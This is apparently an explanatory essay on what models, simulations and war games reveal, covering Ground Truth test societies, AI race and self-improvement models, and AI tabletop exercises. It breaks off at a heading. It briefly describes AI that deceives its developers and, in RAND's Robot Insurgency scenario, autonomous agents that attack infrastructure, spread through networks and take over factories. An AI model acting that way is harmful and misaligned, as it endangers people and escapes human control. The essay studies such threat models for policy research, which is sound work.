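A model can show that an outcome has more than one possible explanation. Animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious fighting, and biologists used to explain this by saying that restraint benefits the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 that selection among individuals could be enough to explain it. In the simplest version of their model, "hawks" always fight, while "doves" retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If a piece of food adds 4 points and an injury subtracts 10, two hawks that meet average (4 - 10)/2 = -3 points each, because one gets the food and the other gets hurt. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 2 each.

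If everyone else is a hawk, a dove does better than they do, because 0 is more than -3. If everyone else is a dove, a hawk does better, because 4 is more than 2. If *h* is the share of hawks, the two types do equally well when

-3*h* + 4(1 - *h*) = 2(1 - *h*)

which gives *h* = 0.4. So 60 per cent of the population remain doves, although nothing in the model favours the good of the species. In fact, the average animal gets 1.2 points at this balance and would get 2 if all were doves. The model doesn't show that real restraint evolved this way, but it does show that we can't infer selection for the good of the species from restraint alone.

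Models can also refute claims that something is impossible, though sometimes only in a weak sense. In 1954, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain assumptions, an economy of competitive markets has a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market. No real economy meets all their assumptions. But if the equations had no solution, no economy could work as the equations describe. Tan notes that the theorem was valuable partly because it showed that something earlier theory had taken to be impossible was mathematically possible.

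Sugarscape, an artificial society that Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, shows how a model can reveal a hidden assumption. Its agents live on a grid where sugar grows. They differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they need, and each one moves to the best free spot in view. A later version adds spice, and neighbours trade whenever both would gain. If the agents live forever and their tastes never change, the prices they agree on gradually move close together. If they age, die and are replaced, prices remain scattered. Someone who expects free trade to produce a single market price may not have noticed that this depends on how long the traders live. As Grüne-Yanoff says, these patterns resemble real markets only in a very abstract way, but a model can expose an assumption without a close resemblance.

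Changing one setting at a time can show which setting matters most. In Nigel Gilbert and colleagues' 2008 simulation of the English housing market, the number of first-time buyers had much more influence on prices than interest rates did. The model didn't predict the fall in house prices that soon followed, but a drop in first-time buyers contributed to it, because many could no longer afford a home once banks began to demand large deposits.

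Finally, an unrealistic model can help researchers decide what to measure in the real world. Verreault-Julien says economists use the perfectly competitive economy as a benchmark. If an actual market works less well, they look for an assumption of the model that the market violates, such as the assumption that buyers know as much as sellers. Similarly, researchers could simulate a market of AI traders that never make secret agreements and use it to decide which prices would be suspicious.

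### When models agree

A model that can't be checked against observation can still be compared with other models. Robustness analysis means changing a model's assumptions, or building it in another way, to see whether the result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model could be as general, realistic and precise as biologists would like, so they should study the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

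Grüne-Yanoff is troubled by how many different household rules could lead to much the same population. If many do, that is a problem for finding out which rules the people followed, but it gives us more reason to think that the size of the population didn't depend on them.

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they can go wrong independently. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But if they share an assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were false, the chance is at least 10 per cent. Adding a hundred more models with the same assumption would not bring it below that.

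Models that share an assumption can agree with one another and still be wrong. Different versions of the Anasazi model used similar or varied households, fixed or random characteristics, and individuals in place of households. In every version people moved because of food or marriage, and the settlement survived past 1300. Without the archaeological record, which shows that the valley was completely abandoned, this agreement would have looked like good evidence that some people stayed. Simulated societies of chatbots may have a similar problem, since agents that run on the same language model share its tendencies.

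Artificial worlds are attractive partly because they seem to avoid the compromise Levins described, but that is a reason for more caution. The programmer can make the rules exact, give every inhabitant a history, and measure anything at any moment. A world with no counterpart can't be unrealistic in the ordinary sense, because there is nothing for it to misrepresent. The detail makes the world convincing, but it doesn't make a real society any more likely to behave in the same way.

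### Can researchers recover the rules of a simulated society?

Social scientists can rarely check whether they have understood a society correctly, because nobody has a list of the true causes of what happens in it. DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Ground Truth to address this problem. Programmers would create simulated societies whose rules they knew, and researchers who didn't know the rules would try to work them out.

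Four teams built the societies: a city where people worked, ate out and made friends, a society with elections and competing groups, one that faced a hurricane, and a state in civil conflict. The work lasted 30 months and had three rounds, according to *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022). In each round, the researchers had to diagram what caused what, predict what would happen next, and recommend actions to achieve a goal. They had to request most of their data in the first two rounds, for example by proposing a survey, and received all the data in the last.

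*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports how the two main research teams scored. The ranges below cover both teams and all three rounds. They leave out predictions and recommendations for the civil conflict because a technical problem made them impossible to score.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| True variables found | 6% | 62% |
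| True causal links found | 0% | 27% |
| Predictions in the acceptable range | 4% | 75% |
| Recommendations in the acceptable range | 25% | 100% |

At least half the variables the teams named were real, so they were better at avoiding false variables than at finding true ones. More data didn't reliably help. A third team analysed both the data the others had requested and the complete data from the first round, and with the complete data it did better on the hurricane but worse on the society with elections.

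Graziul and colleagues, one of the two main teams, acknowledge several mistakes. They never discovered that the city had a process for eating, because they thought data such as restaurant visits were enough to understand hunger. That process later proved crucial to how disease spread. They also assumed from a variable called "has Child" that there were families, but it only meant that a person had higher expenses. In the civil conflict, they assumed that everyone was trying to maximise some fixed benefit, but people's goals changed with their experiences. The team found this society fairly intuitive once they learned its rules, and thought that interviewing its inhabitants would have helped, but the inhabitants were not programmed to answer questions.

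These mistakes are relevant to artificial societies of AI agents, where it's also tempting to read human motives into a label. The researchers knew they were looking at a program and had far more data than any sociologist has, but they still missed most of the causes of its behavior.

However, the teams were sometimes very good at recommending what to do. In the second and third rounds, all of both teams' recommendations for the city were acceptable, although neither team had found more than 17 per cent of its causal links. In one of those rounds, a team with a perfect score for recommendations got only 4 per cent of its predictions right. Naugle and colleagues found that causal understanding, taken by itself, did not correlate significantly with performance on the other two tasks. It did help to account for the scores in a combined analysis, but there were too few teams and societies to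 be confident of either result. The teams also said they had largely ignored their causal diagrams when making predictions and recommendations.

The Chicago team got its best result on a task in the city, which was to choose 200 people who would form as many friendships as possible. A random group averaged 5.05 friends each. The team submitted four trial groups and saw the result of each. Choosing people to match the city's mix of age, education and income gave 6.15, and two other methods gave 5.87 and 6.36. The fourth grouped people by where they lived, gave more weight to homes whose residents had many friends, and reached 15.04. The team based its final choice on this method and scored 14.10.

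All four methods had seemed reasonable in advance, and the team was moderately surprised by which one did best. They found out because someone could run the city with each group and report the result. If nobody had built the city yet, they would have had to choose among the four without knowing that one was more than twice as good as the others.

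## What do mathematical models of AI development show about its course?

Several groups of economists and philosophers have written equations for how AI development might go, including whether rival AI companies will cut corners and whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research. They can't try out these possibilities the way the researchers did in the simulated city.

These models represent the future AI with a few numbers. Race models use the probability that the finished system causes a disaster. They therefore give the same results for an AI that deceives its developers and one that fails because of a programming error, if both are equally likely to cause a disaster. Models of research use a quantity called software quality or capability, which rises as research accumulates and then speeds up the research.

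Most of the race models need only algebra, so a reader can easily check every step, unlike in a large simulated world. But each number in these models summarises something complicated that nobody has measured, and changing the number can completely change the result.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* - *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 - *s*.

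Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 - *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, overtaking is worth just under *s* - 0.2 to the follower, because that is the chance that its own AI would work. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × *s*, the value of the leader's success multiplied by its probability. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

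0.5*s* ≥ *s* - 0.2

which is true up to *s* = 0.4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the follower could get almost 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by staying behind.

The same reasoning gives the paper's general rule that the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader chooses complete safety. Nobody in this race wants a disaster, and the leader would take every precaution if it had no competitor.

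Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and vary how much the teams know when they choose their precautions. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
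| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The first column shows the paper's most surprising result, that teams take fewer risks when they are ignorant. If *n* equally ignorant teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more than a rival's. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this equals 1, which means complete safety. A team that knows it is just behind has a much stronger reason to reduce safety, because a small cut could put it ahead.

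But secrecy can also increase the risk. In the first row, the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public, because a leader with public information can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful, as it is in a quarter of races between two such teams. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only the less capable teams take risks, and an incapable team is unlikely to win against many others.

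We can lower the risk in this model by merging teams, reducing enmity, or favouring kinds of AI for which recklessness brings little advantage. How much these changes would help real companies depends on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, which Armstrong and colleagues chose for simplicity.

### Letting recklessness spread

The teams in Armstrong's model calculate their best choice. *To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han and colleagues, instead uses evolutionary game theory. Developers race in pairs, and each is either careful or reckless. Reckless developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers copy whoever is doing well, so the more profitable way of working spreads through the population over time.

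For example, suppose that the prize is worth 1, far more than anything earned along the way, and that reckless developers work 1.5 times as fast. When they win, they therefore earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time. Two careful developers get an average of 0.5 each, while a careful developer gets nothing against a reckless one. If *q* is the chance of avoiding disaster, a reckless developer gets 1.5*q* against a careful one and 0.75*q* against another reckless one.

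In a population that is half careful and half reckless, careful members get an average payoff of 0.25 and reckless members get 1.125*q*, where *q* is the probability of avoiding disaster. Recklessness therefore spreads unless *q* is below 0.22, which means a disaster risk above 78 per cent. But each member gets 0.5 if everyone is careful and 0.75*q* if everyone is reckless, so universal caution is better once the risk exceeds 33 per cent.

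Regulation would help these developers when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range they become careful without it, and below it the rules would leave them worse off. Han and colleagues conclude that whether to regulate depends on the risk and on how soon someone could win the race. However, this example includes only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also hurt other people, it would be worth imposing caution at a lower risk.

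### When rivals hold back

People who argue for racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this case in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) In their table of payoffs, two countries that hold back get 3 each and two that race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

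Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out the damage that racing does to the winner, through accidents, misuse or a war to stop it. They also doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate the others. If these objections lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, neither country gains by racing while the other holds back. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

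*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same idea precise. Two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant thinking, or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses *C*. A safe win is worth 1, so if *C* is 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit, which changes the result.

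Suppose that the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the outcome depends fairly closely on who works faster. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. According to the paper's formulas, a state that races alone raises its chance to 82 per cent, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 - 0.15*C*)

which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Above that level, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if its rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pausing is worthwhile only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both a mutual pause and a mutual race can last. Below 1.6, both states race. If *C* is 0, a catastrophe is no worse than losing, as in Armstrong's model at maximum enmity, and the race returns.

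If one state is ahead by 0.2, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. With a *C* of 2, the leader then pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races anyway because that is its only good chance of catching up.

The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are more worried about AI, citing polls, open letters and the creation of government safety institutes. These may show that people now think a catastrophe would be worse than they once thought, but we can't infer from them whether a government would value *C* at 1 or 10. The model's pause is also more attractive than a real one might be. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins the race and builds a superintelligence that is certain to be safe, so the choice is closer to one between risky and perfectly safe development. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and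 two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when AI companies would slow down without government intervention, and find that companies that care only about profit can hold back in their model. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026. In the model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and each sees what the other does. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

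Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race and by 5 per cent when they keep level with the threshold, which carries no risk. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the firms are jointly better off keeping level once that risk exceeds 5 per cent a year, the difference between the growth rates, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, either can be when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high.

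In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden information makes restraint harder. A firm that can keep new capabilities secret until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break a mutual slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer, but their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge whether a risk is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond to each other. Whether real companies should be more open therefore depends partly on whether they could respond to a rival in time.

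### How AI research could speed itself up

The race models set a limit on how fast anyone can work. Other models are used to study whether AI systems could raise that limit by doing AI research themselves. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. Progress is slowing down if the next doubling takes six papers, because the pair needs three months to write them, and speeding up if it takes three papers, which the pair can write in a month and a half.

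To put this in general terms, let software quality double *r* times whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. One doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The amount of research needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor, because every total is that many times the one before. Meanwhile, software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

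2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* - 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, so a small difference in *r* eventually matters a great deal. But the first two doublings take 22.7 months in the fastest of these cases and 26.3 months in the slowest, a difference that an observer would have trouble distinguishing from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

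With an *r* of 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in just over nine years. This can't happen, because there is a limit to how much software can improve on a fixed set of computers. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches that limit, but they don't know how far away it is. Progress could also be fast for a while without accelerating. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

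The formula also assumes that better software speeds up research immediately, but developers may need months to train and test a new system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model, along with a measure of how much harder improvements become. A loop strong enough to accelerate may therefore do so slowly.

### Is *r* above or below 1?

Eth and Davidson take their main estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Its researchers compared how fast software became more efficient with how fast research accumulated, measuring research effort by the number of authors publishing in a field. For image recognition, their middle estimate was 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. They got 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to use limited resources), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic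 puzzles.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards because developers also improve AI systems after training, for example by giving them better tools, and because new systems can do things that older ones couldn't do at all. They think each factor might double *r*, and suggest a value between about 1 and 4, though with high uncertainty. The measured range for image recognition includes values above and below 1, so the case for acceleration depends partly on adjustments for which they have much less data.

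A more serious objection is that researchers had more and more computing power while these measurements were made. If some of the progress came from running more experiments on better computers, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and *r* would be lower for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these effects might not be enough if useful experiments keep getting larger. Nobody has yet tested this by holding the number of chips fixed for several years.

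### Adding chips, money and the rest of the economy

Tom Davidson had already built a larger model for his 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from doing some of the work people do to doing all of it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains that the 2023 model includes hardware research, growing spending on computing power, and the effects of AI that can do only part of the work. In this model, progress can therefore speed up well before AI takes over research completely.

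The model starts with an estimate of the computing power needed to train an AI that could do any intellectual task. It then calculates, year by year, how increased spending and better chips and software bring developers closer to that amount, and how AI speeds up the next year's research by doing the tasks it already can. Some of the starting values come from economic data on the returns to research. The training requirement is much harder to estimate. Davidson relied partly on comparisons between computers and the human brain, for which reasonable guesses differ by many powers of ten.

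GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, adds the wider economy. As AI systems automate more tasks, the economy produces more, and investors decide how much of the proceeds to spend on chips and research. GATE can therefore represent a feedback loop that includes investment as well as research. It uses data on past investment and AI progress where they exist, but there are no data from an economy in which machines can do nearly every job. Users of the online version can change the assumptions and run the model again.

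In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden leave out hardware research and extra spending to study the software loop more closely. They concentrate on four things: how much AI researchers would speed up software progress at first, the value of *r*, the distance to the limits of software, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. This simpler model makes it easier to see which assumption is responsible for a fast result, though it doesn't give dates.

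### The curve behind a forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically within a few years. One of the models used for the scenario predicted when AI could replace the best programmers at an AI company. It was based on the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The model projected the growth of the time horizon to estimate when it would be long enough for AI to replace those programmers.

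In June, the writer titotal published a long critique of the models. One of the main complaints was that many of the runs assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 / (1 - 0.9) = 45 months

from any starting point. The assumption about the curve guarantees an unlimited time horizon in less than four years, whatever AI systems can do today.

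Suppose the goal is a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from tasks of one hour, the curve reaches it in about 24 months. Starting from tasks of one second, far below what AI could do in 2025, it takes about 39 months. Making the starting tasks 3,600 times shorter adds only about 15 months, so the forecast depends mostly on the shape of the curve. If every doubling took 4.5 months instead, the two starting points would give 33 and 86 months.

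Eli Lifland, who led the work on the timelines model, and his colleagues replied that they had reasons to expect doublings to get quicker. A two-month project probably requires few skills that a one-month project doesn't. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an unlimited time horizon, which steady doubling would never produce. Lifland's team also accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model.

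The reply gives a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10 per cent is the right amount. The time horizon data available in 2025 covered only a few years, and curves that gave very different dates could fit them.

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that represents the research loop more explicitly. In this model, AI first speeds up coding and then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find. The modellers use time horizon measurements to estimate when coding will be automated, but rely much more on judgement for taste. People disagree about whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, and users can still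 choose which assumption the model uses.

### How strong is the loop now?

Eth and Davidson's formula applies once AI does all the research, but people still do much of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. This could happen before research is fully automated, but even full automation might not produce it if new improvements became harder to find too quickly.

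Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Data on past models suggest that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which corresponds to an *r* of 1. Then each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

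To estimate how much a point now adds to productivity, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, so the loop is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

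Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result depends heavily on its inputs. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them and because making programmers faster doesn't provide more computing power for experiments. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. But one estimate they cite puts growth in software efficiency at ten times a year, not three. The table shows the results of their formula with these alternative inputs. A result above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

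| Growth in software efficiency | Researchers twice as productive | Researchers four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

In three of the four combinations, the loop is too weak, as Cunningham and colleagues conclude. The fourth gives the opposite result, but it combines the highest efficiency estimate with a productivity figure they don't believe. All four average over a period when AI became much more useful for research, so the latest point on the index may correspond to more than 9 per cent.

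Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests its researchers now find the systems much more useful. But this growth also means research effort may now be increasing much faster than threefold a year. If software efficiency isn't growing faster as well, each unit of research is achieving less, and *r* is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

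Even a loop that passed the threshold could stall. Suppose training an AI requires two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one. Once that process needs almost no computing power, the total has fallen by about half and can hardly fall further. AI might also become much better at work that a computer can easily check, such as optimising code, and improve slowly at everything else. The model would then show software efficiency accelerating rapidly while most of the economy changed little.

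Better estimates would require figures that AI companies have but mostly don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research budgets are divided between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They could find almost no public data on the cost of running AI researchers.

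## What is learned when people play out futures with advanced AI?

In the mathematical race models, a team that has fallen behind can speed up, take more risks or pause, but it can't attack the leader. When people play out the same race in a tabletop exercise, the losing side often attacks. The players can usually try anything they think of, including moves a modeller would have left out.

### How an exercise works

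Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI. Players usually form four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain the rules in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2025. The group includes the game's three senior facilitators.

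Each turn represents two years. A team can take two policy actions of its own invention, such as signing a treaty or offering visas to AI researchers. It also decides which AI research to fund, using a chart that shows which advances depend on which others. The facilitator tracks each team's budget, influence, military strength and cyber strength. New AI products bring problems such as misinformation and unemployment, and a score for global stability tends to fall if nobody deals with them.

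The teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides the outcomes. If China's team secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, the facilitator considers both sides' cyber strength, may roll dice, and decides in private whether the theft succeeds. If a player does something the designers didn't anticipate, the facilitator has to rule on it on the spot.

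Designers represent the AI in different ways. In Intelligence Rising, it is mainly a technology that the teams develop, and when a team deploys the most advanced kind, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, describes Robot Insurgency, in which the designers wrote the AI's actions in advance. In an exercise by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, a person plays the AI and randomly draws its goals, which may be good, bad or a mixture. Unlike a dice roll, a player can make the AI lie, bargain or take advantage of a quarrel. But the player is no cleverer than the other participants, so if the AI is supposed to be superhuman, someone has to decide how much it can achieve.

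### What happened in 43 games

The three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. The others were for groups such as AI companies, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

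The same events kept happening. Companies raced to recruit researchers, and governments used hackers to steal research. Government teams reacted to problems with the last AI products while companies worked on the next ones. Some government teams were still discussing misinformation when a company was about to build the most advanced AI in the game. The American and Chinese governments usually teamed up with their own countries' companies, and when one bloc was about to win, the other often attacked it. The facilitators think the losing side felt justified in attacking because nobody had promised that it could keep its independence afterwards. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

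Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and even then at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. Players who paused before anyone had built the most advanced AI often avoided a catastrophe. But no team that had built such an AI delayed using it because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players worked on AI safety or governance, so they can't simply have been ignorant of the risks. They also knew, though, that the game was nearly over and that nobody would be hurt.

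All these patterns come from what the three facilitators remember. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. To prepare the paper, each reread his own forms and listed what he had noticed. The three then sorted these observations into groups, in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore report most patterns with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. They also acknowledge that the facilitators helped to design the game, made the rulings, compared notes for years and wrote the paper.

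Some of the patterns follow partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments were usually behind. The facilitators observed that nationalising a company was harder in the United States than in China, but the rules required an American team that tried it to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts.

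The rules also make a close finish dangerous. Several teams often deployed the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and the game ended badly if any roll failed. If each AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one team, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. Separate rolls make sense if the systems fail for unrelated reasons. But if all the companies used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of a good ending would stay closer to 70 per cent.

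The facilitators also report that China's team usually acted more consistently than the American one and took safety at least as seriously. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. This is a big change of mind to base on a game played mostly by Europeans and Americans. The facilitators say that many players were less comfortable playing China, and that even American citizens had trouble switching between presidents from different parties.

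### What officials asked for

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are closer to a meeting than a game. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants discuss a crisis, hear how it has developed, and discuss it again.

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

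RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group had one official among its 12 members, and another was all officials.

The participants' plans depended on who was behind the attack, and were incompatible with each other. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if it was an AI acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks. So they asked for a faster way to identify the attacker and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also looked for steps that would make sense in all three cases, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

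Other plans required things the government didn't have. Every group wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but participants didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. They also wanted to coordinate with companies and allies, but members of one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need. Participants in two groups disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also destroy machines needed for the recovery.

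Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another report titled *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. Then a leading American company claims to have built it already and asks the government for support. Participants often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants' advice depended on what they thought AGI was and how much they thought the first country to build it would gain.

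RAND has continued its *Infinite Potential* series with ten exercises in which 119 people dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The participants' top priority was better monitoring for outbreaks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. The officials spent time arguing about whether this was a national crisis, and later asked for thresholds agreed in advance.

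Participants in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European sessions all wanted governments to be better at judging AI systems for themselves. This agreement across countries and scenarios is some evidence that governments lack this ability, but the designers made the ability important each time by giving players an attacker nobody could identify, a company's claim to have built AGI, or a model that only its developer could assess. If a scenario had given the government good information but no legal power to act, players would probably have asked for different things.

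### Changing one government

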